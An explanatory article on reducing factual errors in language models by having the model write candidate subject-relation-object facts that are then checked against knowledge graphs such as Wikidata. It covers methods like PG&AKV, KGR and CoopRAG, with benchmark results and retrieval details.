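# Checking a language model's candidate facts against a knowledge base: pseudo-triple generation and atomic verification

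## Hallucination, triples and the idea of checking facts one at a time

Pseudo-triple generation with atomic verification is a procedure for reducing factual errors in the answers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Before answering a question, the model writes down the facts it would need as short statements of subject, relation and object, some of which may be false. Software then searches a structured database for facts on the same subjects, a verifier uses them to correct the model's statements, and the model answers from the corrected set. The name comes from PG&AKV (Pseudo-Graph Generation and Atomic Knowledge Verification), a method that Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Enhancing Large Language Models with Pseudo- and Multisource-Knowledge Graphs*.

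### Hallucination

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. For example, Air Canada's support chatbot told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after the date of his ticket. The airline's policy did not allow this, and in February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the company to pay damages. Some researchers dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests a mind that misperceives things. Others write "confabulation" or "factual error".

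Hallucination covers both errors about the world and unfaithfulness to a text the user supplied. If a report gives a company's sales as 40 million and a model's summary gives 60 million, the summary is unfaithful even if 60 million is the true figure. Either kind of error can occur without the other, since a summary may add a true fact that isn't in the report or accurately repeat the report's own mistake. Checking facts against a database addresses errors about the world. Faithfulness still matters at the end, because the model has to answer from the corrected facts and could depart from them.

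Language models hallucinate partly because of how they are trained. Developers first train a model to predict the next word of a text, and it produces a prediction whether or not the training data contained the relevant fact. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that Claude has internal circuits that make it decline to answer by default, and that information about the subject switches these circuits off. Hallucinations occurred when the circuits switched off wrongly, for instance when Claude recognized a name but had little information about the person. If other models fail in the same way, many of their false statements would probably have the right subject and a wrong detail, which is the kind of error a lookup can fix.

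### How often models guess in late 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this failure with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, described the original version, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it with version 1.1, which drops the questions that had become too easy, adds new ones and repairs ambiguous ones. A model can answer each question or decline. The public leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as

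incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

so the rate concerns only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it did not know.

By this measure, the leading models differ widely. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

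False answers make up much less than 59% of all answers, because these models get most of the questions right. Claude Fable 5.2, the leader in November, answers 79% correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It therefore gets about 12 in every 100 questions wrong, and declines or only partly answers about 9. The implied hallucination rate is 12 out of 21, or roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon gets 58 in 100 right and only 4 or 5 wrong, and it leaves far more unanswered. Which of the two is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do to the user. A low rate also doesn't show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%.

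Models have improved, but not steadily. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that when the benchmark came out in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. On the older question set, OpenAI's rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). On the newer set, however, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is 59%, higher than its predecessor's 50%. The questions are deliberately hard, and everyday questions presumably produce fewer errors. Still, the best models state falsehoods when they could decline to answer, and a reader who knows that 12 answers in 100 are wrong cannot tell which 12.

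### Atomic claims

The same difficulty arises within a single answer. Suppose a model writes, "Yao Ming, who was born in Beijing in 1980, played basketball for the Houston Rockets." The sentence is false because Yao was born in Shanghai, but the year and the team are correct. Anyone who judges the sentence as a whole must either discard the correct facts or accept the wrong city. A paragraph of ten such sentences may contain thirty or forty separate assertions, some about well-known matters that the training data repeated thousands of times and some about obscure ones, so we should expect a mixture of true and false.

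An atomic claim is a statement small enough to be judged true or false on its own. The Yao Ming sentence contains at least three: he was born in Beijing, he was born in 1980, he played for the Rockets. Sewon Min and colleagues made this the basis of a widely used measure in 2023 with FActScore. They had language models write biographies, split each biography into atomic claims, and counted how many of the claims Wikipedia supported:

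score = supported claims / all claims

The Yao Ming sentence would score two out of three. In 2023, ChatGPT scored 58% on the biographies. That score is now outdated, but the method of scoring claims one at a time is still used. FActScore checks the claims in an existing text, while the procedure examined here checks a model's facts before it writes an answer from them.

### Triples and knowledge graphs

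A claim is easiest to compare with a database when both have the same form. The usual form is the triple, a fact written as subject, relation and object, such as (Yao Ming, born in, Shanghai). A knowledge graph is a database of triples. It forms a network in which people, places and things are points and the relations are labelled arrows between them. One subject can have any number of arrows. In an extract that Liu and colleagues print, the musician Stevie Wonder has five triples for occupation alone: singer-songwriter, record producer, singer, pianist and vocalist.

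Three knowledge graphs matter most for this procedure. Wikidata, a volunteer-edited graph hosted by the foundation behind Wikipedia, has more than 110 million entries and well over a billion statements about them. Freebase was a similar general-purpose graph that Google bought in 2010 and later closed. Its last public release contained about 1.9 billion triples, and researchers still use parts of it because older sets of test questions depend on it. PrimeKG is far smaller and covers only medicine, with about 129,000 entries, such as diseases, drugs and genes, and some 4 million relationships between them. Even the largest of these graphs omits many true facts.

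Triples also limit what can be expressed. "Yao Ming played for the Rockets" fits into one easily, but "he played for them until injuries ended his career" includes a date and a cause, and a bare triple has no slot for either. Wikidata partly solves this by attaching dates and other qualifiers to its statements. Claims about reputation or taste are even harder to express as triples, which affects how a program finds the facts it needs.

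### Why searching with the question can fail

The standard way to give a language model outside information is retrieval-augmented generation, which Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced under that name in 2020. A program splits a collection of documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. It converts the question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then does not have to rely on what it learned in training. The same technique works on a knowledge graph if the program treats each triple as a very short passage.

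All of this assumes that the question resembles the facts that answer it. Liu and colleagues give the counterexample "Who is the most famous painter in the world". The useful entry in Wikidata is the one for Leonardo da Vinci, but nothing in the question would lead a search to it. Wikidata records that he was a painter, but it records the same of a great many other people and has no triple that ranks them by fame. A search using only the question will probably return facts about painting, or about painters whose entries happen to share the question's wording.

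A language model, however, will readily answer that question with the name Leonardo da Vinci, and a program can then look up the entry for that name. So PG&AKV searches with the model's own candidate facts. Liu and colleagues argue that these facts are useful even when partly hallucinated, because they still indicate which people or things the answer concerns and what one would want to know about them.

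The painter example counts more against stores of triples than against search in general, because plenty of ordinary web pages discuss who the most famous painter is, and a search engine would find them. But the quality of either kind of search depends on what the model can already supply, and a candidate that names the wrong subject will misdirect it. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP" where the context clearly points to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that expands the letters to "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing.

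### The procedure in four steps

Liu and colleagues show the whole sequence with a second example, the question "What kind of chips does the Apple Vision Pro use?" Apple began selling the headset in February 2024 with two chips of its own design, the M2 and the R1. (A revised model of October 2025 has an M5 instead of the M2.) Liu and colleagues chose the question because the product was too new for the models they were using.

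First, the model receives the question with a couple of worked examples and writes a set of candidate triples that would help to answer it. Each is a pseudo-triple, meaning that the model wrote it from memory and nobody has checked it yet. The full set for one question is the pseudo-graph. For the headset, one pseudo-triple was (Vision Pro, comes with, Intel ...). This is wrong, but it is about the right product and has a chip maker where the answer should go.

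Next, a program compares each pseudo-triple with the triples in the knowledge graph and keeps the closest ones, grouped by subject. These form the ground graph, which is the evidence for or against the candidates. A search for "Vision Pro comes with Intel" should find facts about the Vision Pro despite the mistake, because most of the candidate is right.

Then a verifier judges the candidates and corrects them. In PG&AKV the verifier is the same language model, which is given both graphs and instructed to correct the pseudo-graph using the ground graph. A knowledge graph supports a claim if it contains it, contradicts the claim if it contains something incompatible with it, and leaves it unresolved if it contains neither. If the ground graph includes a triple that gives the M2 as the Vision Pro's processor, it contradicts the Intel candidate, and the verifier should replace that candidate.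 If the ground graph has the headset's maker and release date but nothing about its chips, the claim is unresolved, and it is much less obvious what the verifier should do.

Finally the model answers the original question, this time with the corrected graph in front of it.

A pseudo-triple is therefore both a draft of part of the answer and the search term used to find evidence for checking that draft. An error in the object, such as Intel, makes the draft wrong but doesn't affect the search. If the model had written a triple about another company's headset, the search would have returned true facts about the wrong product, and the verifier would have had nothing useful to compare.

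The painter question needs the first step more than the Vision Pro question does. It can't be answered without candidates, whereas the Vision Pro question already names the headset, so a direct search might well have found its entry. For the Vision Pro question, the candidate helps mostly because a pseudo-triple is closer in form to a stored fact than a question is. Liu and colleagues point out that questions are written in continuous language, while triples are short fragments.

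### Where the method comes from

Writing facts as triples before answering slightly predates PG&AKV. In June 2023, Jianing Wang and colleagues published Chain-of-Knowledge prompting, in which the model writes "evidence triples" as part of its reasoning. An accompanying check, F²-Verification, scores the triples for factual accuracy and the explanation for faithfulness. PG&AKV followed in February 2024, with a revised version in March 2025, and uses the candidate triples as search terms for a general-purpose graph. In October 2024, Xiaorui Su and colleagues released KGARevion, which applies the approach to medicine. It checks the model's triples against PrimeKG and returns those that fail for revision. ReGraM, from January 2026, is the most recent closely related method. All four appeared before the models that now lead the AA-Omniscience leaderboard.

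## How the model writes candidate facts

Liu and colleagues first planned to ask the model for triples directly. But a model trained mostly on ordinary prose tends to write phrases, which may not work as triples. In their example, (Yangtze River, flows Hubei), the relation and object are run together, leaving two parts instead of three. The same models wrote program code fairly well, so PG&AKV has the model write the facts as code.

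### A plan, then code

The prompt sets two tasks. The model first lists what it would need to know to answer the question. It then writes that knowledge out, as completely as it can, in Cypher, the language of the graph database Neo4j. Two worked examples show what is wanted. One of them asks whether the Andes or the Himalayas cover more countries. Its plan is to describe both ranges briefly and list the countries in each, and its code has lines such as

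`CREATE (andes)-[:COVERS]->(ecuador:Country {name: "Ecuador"})`

The model writes CREATE statements, which add data to a database. For example, one statement adds Ecuador, labels it a country and draws an arrow marked COVERS to it from the Andes. A program runs all the statements in Neo4j and reads the arrows back as triples, such as (Andes, covers, Ecuador). Neo4j only converts the statements into triples here, and it contains only what the model wrote, which has not yet been checked.

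The plan is useful because the facts needed to answer a question often take a different form from the question itself. A model that answered directly might write (Andes, covers more countries than, Himalayas), and a knowledge graph is unlikely to contain anything comparable. If the model instead lists the countries each range covers, the program has ordinary facts to look up.

GPT-3.5 wrote faulty Cypher for 0.6% of the questions in QALD-10 and SimpleQuestions, two standard test sets. Liu and colleagues saw no such errors elsewhere. The main cause was that the model wrote MATCH, which searches a graph for existing data, instead of CREATE. Liu and colleagues suggest it did this because the Cypher in its training data was mostly searches. The 0.6% counts only code errors, because a false statement in valid Cypher still runs. The paper gives no failure rate for triples requested directly, so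 it is hard to tell how much using code helped.

The detour is probably less necessary now. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) obtained 100 million triples from GPT-4.1 with constrained decoding, which forces a model's output to follow a required format.

### Worked examples with evidence

Chain-of-Knowledge prompting relies on examples alone. In *Boosting Language Models Reasoning with Chain-of-Knowledge Prompting*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) put a few solved questions before the new one. Each solution has a list of "evidence triples", a prose explanation and the answer, and the model imitates the pattern. One test question was whether the sentence "Derrick White backhanded a shot" is plausible. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, the model decided that White, who plays basketball, was probably a hockey player, and answered incorrectly. Writing his sport as a separate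 triple allows a program to check that assumption.

To make these examples, Wang and colleagues picked questions at random and had a model write an explanation for each. They then retrieved related triples from a knowledge base they had assembled from six kinds of source. Five annotators used the triples to write the evidence by hand.

The accuracy of the examples may not matter much, because the model mostly picks up their form. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their examples could contain mistakes, and found no strong connection between the validity of an example's reasoning and the model's performance. PG&AKV's other worked example lists the areas of the Great Lakes in what appears to be a mixture of square miles and square kilometres. It gives Lake Huron less than half the area of Lake Michigan, though Huron is slightly larger.

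### One set of candidates for each answer option

Medical exam questions usually come with options, and KGARevion makes use of them. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KGAREVION*, first have the model pick out the medical concepts in the question. If the options have content of their own, the model writes a separate set of triples for each one. If the options are only yes, no and maybe, it writes a single set from the question. With q for the question, a₁ to aₙ for the options and P for the model's output, the candidates are

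P(q, a₁), P(q, a₂), …, P(q, aₙ) for options with content

P(q) for yes, no or maybe

One sample question asks which gene has a certain role in an inherited eye disease, with HSPA4, HSPA8, HSPA1B and HSPA1A as the options. Su and colleagues argue that a model shown all four together would write more about whichever gene appeared most often in its training data. The order of the options could also influence what it writes. Showing the model one option at a time gives each a comparable amount of evidence.

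The drawback is that the model has to write triples about three wrong answers as well as the right one. Some of these triples will probably describe connections that don't exist, so this design depends heavily on the verifier. It also doesn't suit open questions, which have no options to work through.

### Candidates only when the evidence is partial

ReGraM reverses the order and searches before the model proposes anything. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ReGraM*, split a medical question into as many as three sub-questions and collect up to 15 relevant triples from PrimeKG for each. The number found determines what happens next:

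| Triples found | Mode | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | KG-STRICT | Answers from the retrieved facts alone |
| 1 to 9 | HYBRID | Proposes further triples, which a verifier checks |
| None | LLM-GUESS | Answers from memory and says so |

In HYBRID mode, the prompt limits the model to the people, drugs, genes and other entries that the search has already returned, and to relations from a fixed list. The model can therefore propose a new link between a retrieved drug and a retrieved disease, but it can't add a drug that the search didn't return. Generate-on-Graph, a 2024 method, also has a model write triples to fill gaps in a graph.

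This prevents the model from inventing much, but it also removes the main advantage of pseudo-triples as search terms. ReGraM could not get from "the most famous painter" to Leonardo da Vinci unless the first search had already found him. The thresholds are also crude, because ten facts about a drug's side effects don't help answer a question about which gene it targets. Lee and colleagues reduce the risk of irrelevant facts by ranking triples partly on their similarity to the sub-question, but the choice of mode still depends on how many triples there are.

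### Leaving a blank instead of guessing

Unlike these methods, which let the model guess when it is unsure, *Cooperative Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Question Answering* (Ko, Seo and Kim, 2025) tells it to leave a marked blank. The system, CoopRAG, has the model break a question into sub-questions and a chain of triples, with one marker for anything it is unsure of and another for the final answer. For the question "The city where Alex Shevelev died is the capital of what region?", a suitable chain would be (Alex Shevelev, died in, *unknown*) and (*unknown*, capital of, *answer*). The program searches with the question, the sub-questions and the chain, and the model then fills the blanks from the retrieved documents.

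Ko and colleagues compared this with a version without uncertainty markers, on three sets of questions that each require several facts. The table shows the share of relevant documents among the top two results and the share of answers that matched the reference exactly.

| Test set | Documents found, no blanks | With blanks | Exact answers, no blanks | With blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 86.9% | 88.1% | 60.9% | 65.6% |
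| MuSiQue | 55.2% | 59.6% | 47.2% | 52.3% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 73.8% | 80.4% | 65.6% | 71.7% |

The version without blanks also skipped the later step of completing the chain, so the better answers could come from either change. The search results are clearer evidence because the search happens before the model fills anything in. They suggest that a wrong guess in the chain harms retrieval somewhat, by an amount that varies considerably between test sets.

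CoopRAG searches text documents, and Ko and colleagues leave knowledge graphs to future work. A blank can also prevent a search that needs the model's guess as its starting point. For example, a chain that begins with an unknown painter contains no name to look up. The method also requires a model to recognize gaps in its own knowledge, and AA-Omniscience results suggest that many current models often fail to do this. An explicit instruction to leave blanks may help.

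### Extracting claims from a finished draft

Another approach is to let the model answer first and check the answer afterwards. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucinations via Autonomous Knowledge Graph-based Retrofitting*, did this with a system called KGR. Asked for the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father, ChatGPT wrote that the father was Nicolas Chopin, born on June 17, 1771. KGR then goes through five steps, with the language model doing the work in each apart from the lookup itself:

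1. It splits the draft into atomic claims, here the father's name and his date of birth.
2. It picks out the important names in the claims and fetches their triples from Wikidata.
3. It selects the relevant triples, working through them in batches because there may be too many to read at once.
4. It compares each claim with the selected triples and suggests a correction. Wikidata has April 15, 1771.
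5. It rewrites the draft accordingly.

The system can repeat the cycle. In the Shevelev example, ChatGPT's draft said he died in Moscow, the capital of the Central Federal District. Wikidata lists Rome as his place of death. After one round, the draft had the right city but still named the Russian region. In the next round, the system looked up Rome and changed the region to Lazio. A method that searches only once might well miss the wrong region, because its candidate fact about the region would be about Moscow.

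Guan and colleagues tested KGR on about 50 questions each from SimpleQuestions, Mintaka and HotpotQA. Each SimpleQuestions question needs one fact, while many in the other two sets need several. They compared KGR with the unaided model, with step-by-step reasoning, and with a lookup that used only the names in the question. The figures are percentages of answers that matched exactly.

| Model and test set | Unaided | Step by step | Lookup from question | KGR |
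|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, SimpleQuestions | 22.0 | 10.0 | 54.0 | 58.0 |
| ChatGPT, Mintaka | 42.9 | 53.1 | 48.0 | 53.1 |
| ChatGPT, HotpotQA | 18.4 | 24.5 | 28.0 | 32.7 |
| text-davinci-003, SimpleQuestions | 34.7 | 38.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 |
| text-davinci-003, Mintaka | 36.7 | 46.3 | 44.0 | 52.0 |
| text-davinci-003, HotpotQA | 22.4 | 29.2 | 22.0 | 34.0 |

KGR beats the unaided model in every comparison, often by a wide margin. Its lead over the question-only lookup is less certain, because each question is worth about two points and several of the gaps are only two or three questions. The largest gap is 12 points, for text-davinci-003 on HotpotQA. The pattern still makes sense, because a one-fact question already names the thing to look up, so the draft adds little, while a question with an intermediate step, such as the identity of Chopin's father, needs a name that only the draft supplies.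 Both models are long obsolete, and current models would presumably score higher unaided.

### What each order can find

An advantage of checking a draft is that the claims come from the text the user would otherwise have read, including its reasoning. With PG&AKV, the model writes the answer after the check, so it can add a claim that was never in the pseudo-graph. Liu and colleagues report that their models largely kept to the graph when answering, but the procedure doesn't require this.

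Checking a draft does little to reveal what the draft left out. If someone asks for the pioneers of artificial intelligence and the draft names two, KGR will check only those two. PG&AKV instead prompts the model for as full a graph as possible, and the search may return people the model didn't mention. Writing candidates first should therefore suit open questions with many acceptable answers, while checking a draft should suit questions where one wrong step spoils the result. No study covered here compares the two approaches on the same questions with the same model.

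Extraction also introduces errors. The model must replace the pronoun in "He was born on June 17, 1771" with a name before the sentence is usable as a claim, and Guan and colleagues found that heavy use of pronouns caused problems. But they traced most failures to the choice of names and facts to look up. The model sometimes chose words as common as "films" or "apple" and retrieved many irrelevant triples. PG&AKV avoids the extraction step because its candidates are already triples.

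### When a false candidate misleads the search

A false candidate can still be a good search term if its subject and relation are right, as with the Intel chip in the Vision Pro. Similarly, the date in the Chopin draft is wrong, but the claim leads to Nicolas Chopin's entry, which has the correct date.

The method can fail when the model misidentifies the subject. In one failure that Liu and colleagues report, the pseudo-graph describes "Madam Satan" as a jazz nightclub in Philadelphia with a capacity of 500. (*Madam Satan* is also a 1930 film musical by Cecil B. DeMille.) The search returned facts about Stevie Wonder and the Hungarian singer Kati Kovács. Liu and colleagues blame a filtering step that discarded the correct entry, but the candidate facts probably contributed, since one gives jazz as the music genre and both singers' entries also list jazz. Without any facts about Madam Satan,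 the verifier could not have corrected the candidates.

Errors can also spread from one candidate fact to the next. If Moscow is the object of one triple and the subject of another, a mistake about where Shevelev died leads to one search on the right person and another on the wrong city. Long chains are therefore more prone to error than separate facts about a subject named in the question.

### How often model-written triples are true

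*Is Large Language Model Good at Triple Set Prediction?* (Yuan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) tests how well models infer missing triples from a rule, which has little to do with memory. The models received part of a graph of family relationships and a rule, for instance that the brother of someone's father is that person's uncle, and had to work out the missing triples. The people had codes for names, so nothing the models had learned in training could help. Only 2.8% of the triples that GPT-3.5 predicted were correct, and 14.0% of GPT-4o's, but anything outside the held-out set of missing triples counted as wrong. The models sometimes reasoned from triples that weren't in the input, and sometimes didn't follow the rule.

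The GPTKB project comes closer to what happens in a pseudo-graph. Its software asks a model for everything it can state about one subject, as triples, and then repeats the request for each new name that appears. Hu and colleagues started GPT-4.1 on the American engineer Vannevar Bush and stopped after 18 days and $14,136 in fees, with triples on 6.1 million subjects. They checked 1,000 of the triples at random against the web with an automated method, and 100 by hand:

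| Check | True | False | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, 1,000 triples | 75.5% | 19.5% | 5.0% |
| Manual, 100 triples | 75% | 14% | 11% |

The last column covers statements that were merely plausible or that nobody could settle, often because they made little sense. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) includes an entry from the project's earlier version that mixes true and false triples. Most of the triples about the cartoonist Jorge Cham are correct, but the model made up his spouse.

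If three in four triples are true and errors are independent, a pseudo-graph of ten triples has about a 6% chance of being entirely true. In practice, errors probably cluster on obscure subjects, so some pseudo-graphs will be entirely correct and others mostly wrong. An accuracy of 75% is far below what builders of knowledge bases accept. *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* (2023) cites a validated accuracy above 95% for the knowledge base Yago and judges that GPT-4's statements generally fall short of the usual standard. Candidate triples don't have to meet that standard if the check works.

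In September and October 2026, Giordano and Razniewski (2026, *Beyond Questions*) asked 20 more recent models for triples about 10,000 subjects drawn at random from Wikipedia. Another model judged whether the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents supported each triple. Commercial models wrote the best triples, though several open-weight models, which anyone can download, came close. Requiring the models to follow a standard scheme, such as Wikidata's, raised the share of supported triples but reduced how much of the reference material the triples covered. PG&AKV, by contrast, lets the model name its relations freely.

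"Supported" is a stricter test than "true", because a true statement fails it when the collected documents don't mention the fact. The judge was also somewhat too strict, finding support for only 91.5% of triples extracted from the Wikipedia articles themselves. But it rarely accepted false triples, passing just 2.2% of those whose object Giordano and Razniewski had replaced with a wrong one. The models' real accuracy is therefore probably somewhat higher than the supported share.

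None of this measures pseudo-triples directly, and Liu and colleagues don't report what proportion of theirs were true. In GPTKB the model chooses which facts to state, but to answer a question it must produce a particular one, so its candidates for hard questions may well be less accurate than these figures suggest.

Omissions may be a larger problem than errors. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) had three families of models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, checked a sample claim by claim, and concluded that the models failed more often by leaving things out than by getting them wrong. The wording of the request also affects what a model writes down, as *GPTKB Studio* (2026) notes of its own tool for extracting triples. For PG&AKV, a missing candidate can be worse than a false one, because a false one still starts a search.

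## Finding the matching facts in the knowledge base

A pseudo-triple and the stored fact that would confirm or correct it often use different words. A model might write that the Vision Pro "comes with" an Intel chip, while the knowledge graph lists the product as "Apple Vision Pro" and its chip under "CPU". A search for identical text would find nothing, so PG&AKV searches by meaning.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

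Retrieval-augmented generation represents meaning as lists of numbers called embeddings, or vectors. A trained network called an encoder produces them. Wikimedia Deutschland, the association that develops Wikidata, gives the example in its *Wikidata Embedding Project Glossary* (2025) of a search for "vehicle" that also finds "car". PG&AKV uses Sentence-BERT, a 2019 encoder for whole sentences.

Before encoding a stored triple, a program has to turn it into text. Wikidata stores Franz Liszt's citizenship as three codes, Q41309, P27 and Q171150. *Common Corpus* (2025), a collection of training text for language models, replaces the codes with their labels to get "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary". This text is clumsy but accurate. A language model would write a smoother sentence but might change the claim. When *OMNIA* (2026), a method for filling gaps in knowledge graphs,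 had a model rewrite 500 candidate triples as sentences, the meaning changed in 38 of them. Explicitly instructing the model to leave invalid facts as they were, without negating them, reduced that number to zero.

Cosine similarity measures how close two vectors a and b are:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For the short vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds of numbers.

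"Yao Ming was born in Beijing" and "Yao Ming was born in Shanghai" should score as very similar, so a high similarity score helps find the evidence for checking a claim but doesn't show whether the claim is true.

### From ten matches to a few entities

Liu and colleagues narrow the search in four steps:

1. The program compares each pseudo-triple with the stored triples and keeps the 10 most similar.
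2. It groups these matches by subject. Ten pseudo-triples can bring in up to 100 matches about many different people and things, sometimes more text than the model can take in at once.
3. It counts the subjects in the pseudo-graph and keeps that number of retrieved entities, choosing those with the most triples.
4. It averages the similarity scores of each remaining entity's triples and drops any entity whose average is below 0.7.

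The triples of the surviving entities form the ground graph. The pruning doesn't use a language model. Think-on-Graph, an earlier method, used one to score relations, and Liu and colleagues worried that the model's errors would accumulate. They don't specify whether step 3 counts an entity's triples in the whole graph or only among the matches, but they say the step is meant to remove obscure entries that share a famous name, which suggests the whole graph.

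Suppose a pseudo-graph about the Vision Pro has two subjects, so two entities remain after step 3. The stored triples and similarity values in this example are invented.

| Entity | Retrieved triple | Similarity | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Vision Pro | CPU, Apple M2 | 0.84 | 0.79 | Kept |
| | manufacturer, Apple | 0.78 | | |
| | operating system, visionOS | 0.75 | | |
| HTC Vive Pro | manufacturer, HTC | 0.72 | 0.66 | Dropped |
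| | instance of, headset | 0.66 | | |
| | release year, 2018 | 0.60 | | |

The program drops the Vive Pro even though one of its triples scored above 0.7. That is correct here, but averaging can also discard a useful entity. If one triple contains the answer and scores 0.90, while five others about the same entity score 0.60, the average is 0.65 and the program discards the answer.

### Searching without a query language

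The exact way to get a fact out of Wikidata is to write a query in a language called SPARQL. This one asks for the birthplace of the writer Douglas Adams:

`SELECT ?place WHERE { wd:Q42 wdt:P19 ?place }`

A Wikidata query for Douglas Adams's place of birth returns Cambridge. Writing the query requires knowing that Adams is Q42 and "place of birth" is P19, and language models are unreliable with such codes. When Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the Yellow River's code, it gave the wrong one. Freebase uses different codes and sometimes arranges the same facts differently, so a query written for Wikidata won't work on Freebase. An embedding search needs only readable labels, so the same program can search either graph.

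Liu and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5. They scored SimpleQuestions by the percentage of correct answers. They scored Nature Questions, a set of 50 everyday questions they wrote, from 0 to 100 by how much the wording of the model's answers overlapped with reference answers.

| Test set | Step by step, no graph | With Freebase | With Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | 22.0 | 38.2 | 28.1 |
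| Nature Questions | 23.2 | 26.7 | 37.5 |

Both graphs improved the scores, but the choice of graph mattered a good deal. SimpleQuestions comes from Freebase, where one triple answers each question, and Liu and colleagues note that Wikidata sometimes needs several triples for the same fact. Freebase probably did little for Nature Questions because that set includes questions about recent developments and Freebase closed years ago. The figures are somewhat uncertain, since the paper's main results give 34.3 instead of 38.2 for what appears to be the same test on SimpleQuestions.

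Unlike an exact query, a similarity search can miss matching facts and never returns an empty result. An exact query for the countries that the Andes cross returns all the ones in the graph, or an empty list if there are none. A similarity search returns the ten nearest triples, even if they are poor matches, and ten may be too few for a long list. Researchers have tried to get the benefits of both. *Making Mathematical Knowledge Explainable, Accessible and Interoperable Through Large Language Model Integration* (2026) describes a server that makes the classes and properties of one mathematical database searchable by meaning, so software can look up their codes instead of guessing them. *Hybrid Structured and Similarity Queries over Wikidata plus Embeddings with Kypher-V*, by Chalupsky and Szekely, combines exact conditions and similarity search in a single query language.

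Liu and colleagues also tried searching with the question itself. On QALD-10, where many questions need several facts, GPT-3.5 then answered 34.2% correctly, compared with 38.7% without retrieval and 48.6% with PG&AKV. GPT-4 answered 46.2% correctly when searching with the question, 44.7% without retrieval and 56.5% with PG&AKV. These results support searching with candidate facts, although PG&AKV's lead also includes the benefit of writing and correcting those candidates.

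### Searching a subset

These experiments searched only a part of Wikidata, which Liu and colleagues extracted to suit the questions, and a part of FB2M, an extract of Freebase with about two million entries. They don't explain how they chose the parts. A smaller collection has fewer namesakes and fewer irrelevant facts that resemble a candidate, so the search was easier than it would be in practice. It may have been much easier if they built the subset around the entries that the questions concern. For QALD-10, they could have used the copy of Wikidata that Usbeck, Yan and colleagues (2022) published in *QALD-10 Wikidata Dump* so that researchers could compare systems fairly on that test.

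One reason to use a subset is storage. A typical Sentence-BERT vector has 768 numbers and takes about 3 kilobytes, so a billion triples would need about 3 terabytes before indexing. *Bridging Modalities and Transferring Knowledge* (2025) encodes each entity and relation once, instead of encoding every triple. It finds likely matches for the subject, relation and object separately, then uses a second model to compare complete triples.

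Comparing subject, relation and object separately also shows where a mismatch lies. PG&AKV has only an overall similarity score. If a pseudo-triple and a stored triple score 0.75, they might concern the same headset but different chips, which is useful evidence, or different headsets with the same chip, which could mislead the verifier. *Do LLMs Understand Context?* (2026) scores the three parts individually to distinguish wrong entities from wrong relations.

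### Which Yao Ming?

Entity linking means deciding which entry in the knowledge base a name refers to. Liu and colleagues count seven Wikidata entries labelled "Yao Ming". PG&AKV gives priority to the one with the most triples, which is the basketball player, and most people who ask where Yao Ming was born mean him.

Someone asking about an obscure namesake of the basketball player would get the wrong evidence. Even if the question and the pseudo-triples gave the namesake's profession, the program could discard his entry for having too few triples before it averaged any similarity scores. The verifier might then replace a true statement about him with a fact about the player. Liu and colleagues list the lack of an entity-linking step as an advantage of their method, but the pruning effectively links names to entries, mainly by fame.

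The text around a name is usually a better guide. Wikimedia Deutschland's *Vector Database*, the documentation for a search service described below, recommends finding all the entries that match a name by keyword, then comparing their vectors with the vector of the surrounding text. A sentence about a painter called Yao Ming should then lead to the painter, if he has an entry. *BYOKG-RAG* (2025) delays the choice by keeping three entries per name by default. It matches names by spelling, by embedding or by both, and can link "Jamaican people" to "Jamaica". *ClaimPKG* (2025) instead prevents the model from writing any entity name that isn't in the graph. This rules out misspelled and invented names, but it can't determine which of seven entities with the same name the model meant.

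In medicine, the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) gives a single code to the different names of a concept, so "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" share a code. Su and colleagues' KGARevion uses these codes to map the subject and object of each candidate to entries in PrimeKG. It then retrieves vectors that represent each entry's position in the graph and passes them to the verifier along with the candidate, whereas PG&AKV collects a list of facts. If a name has no counterpart in PrimeKG, the verifier receives no such vector for it.

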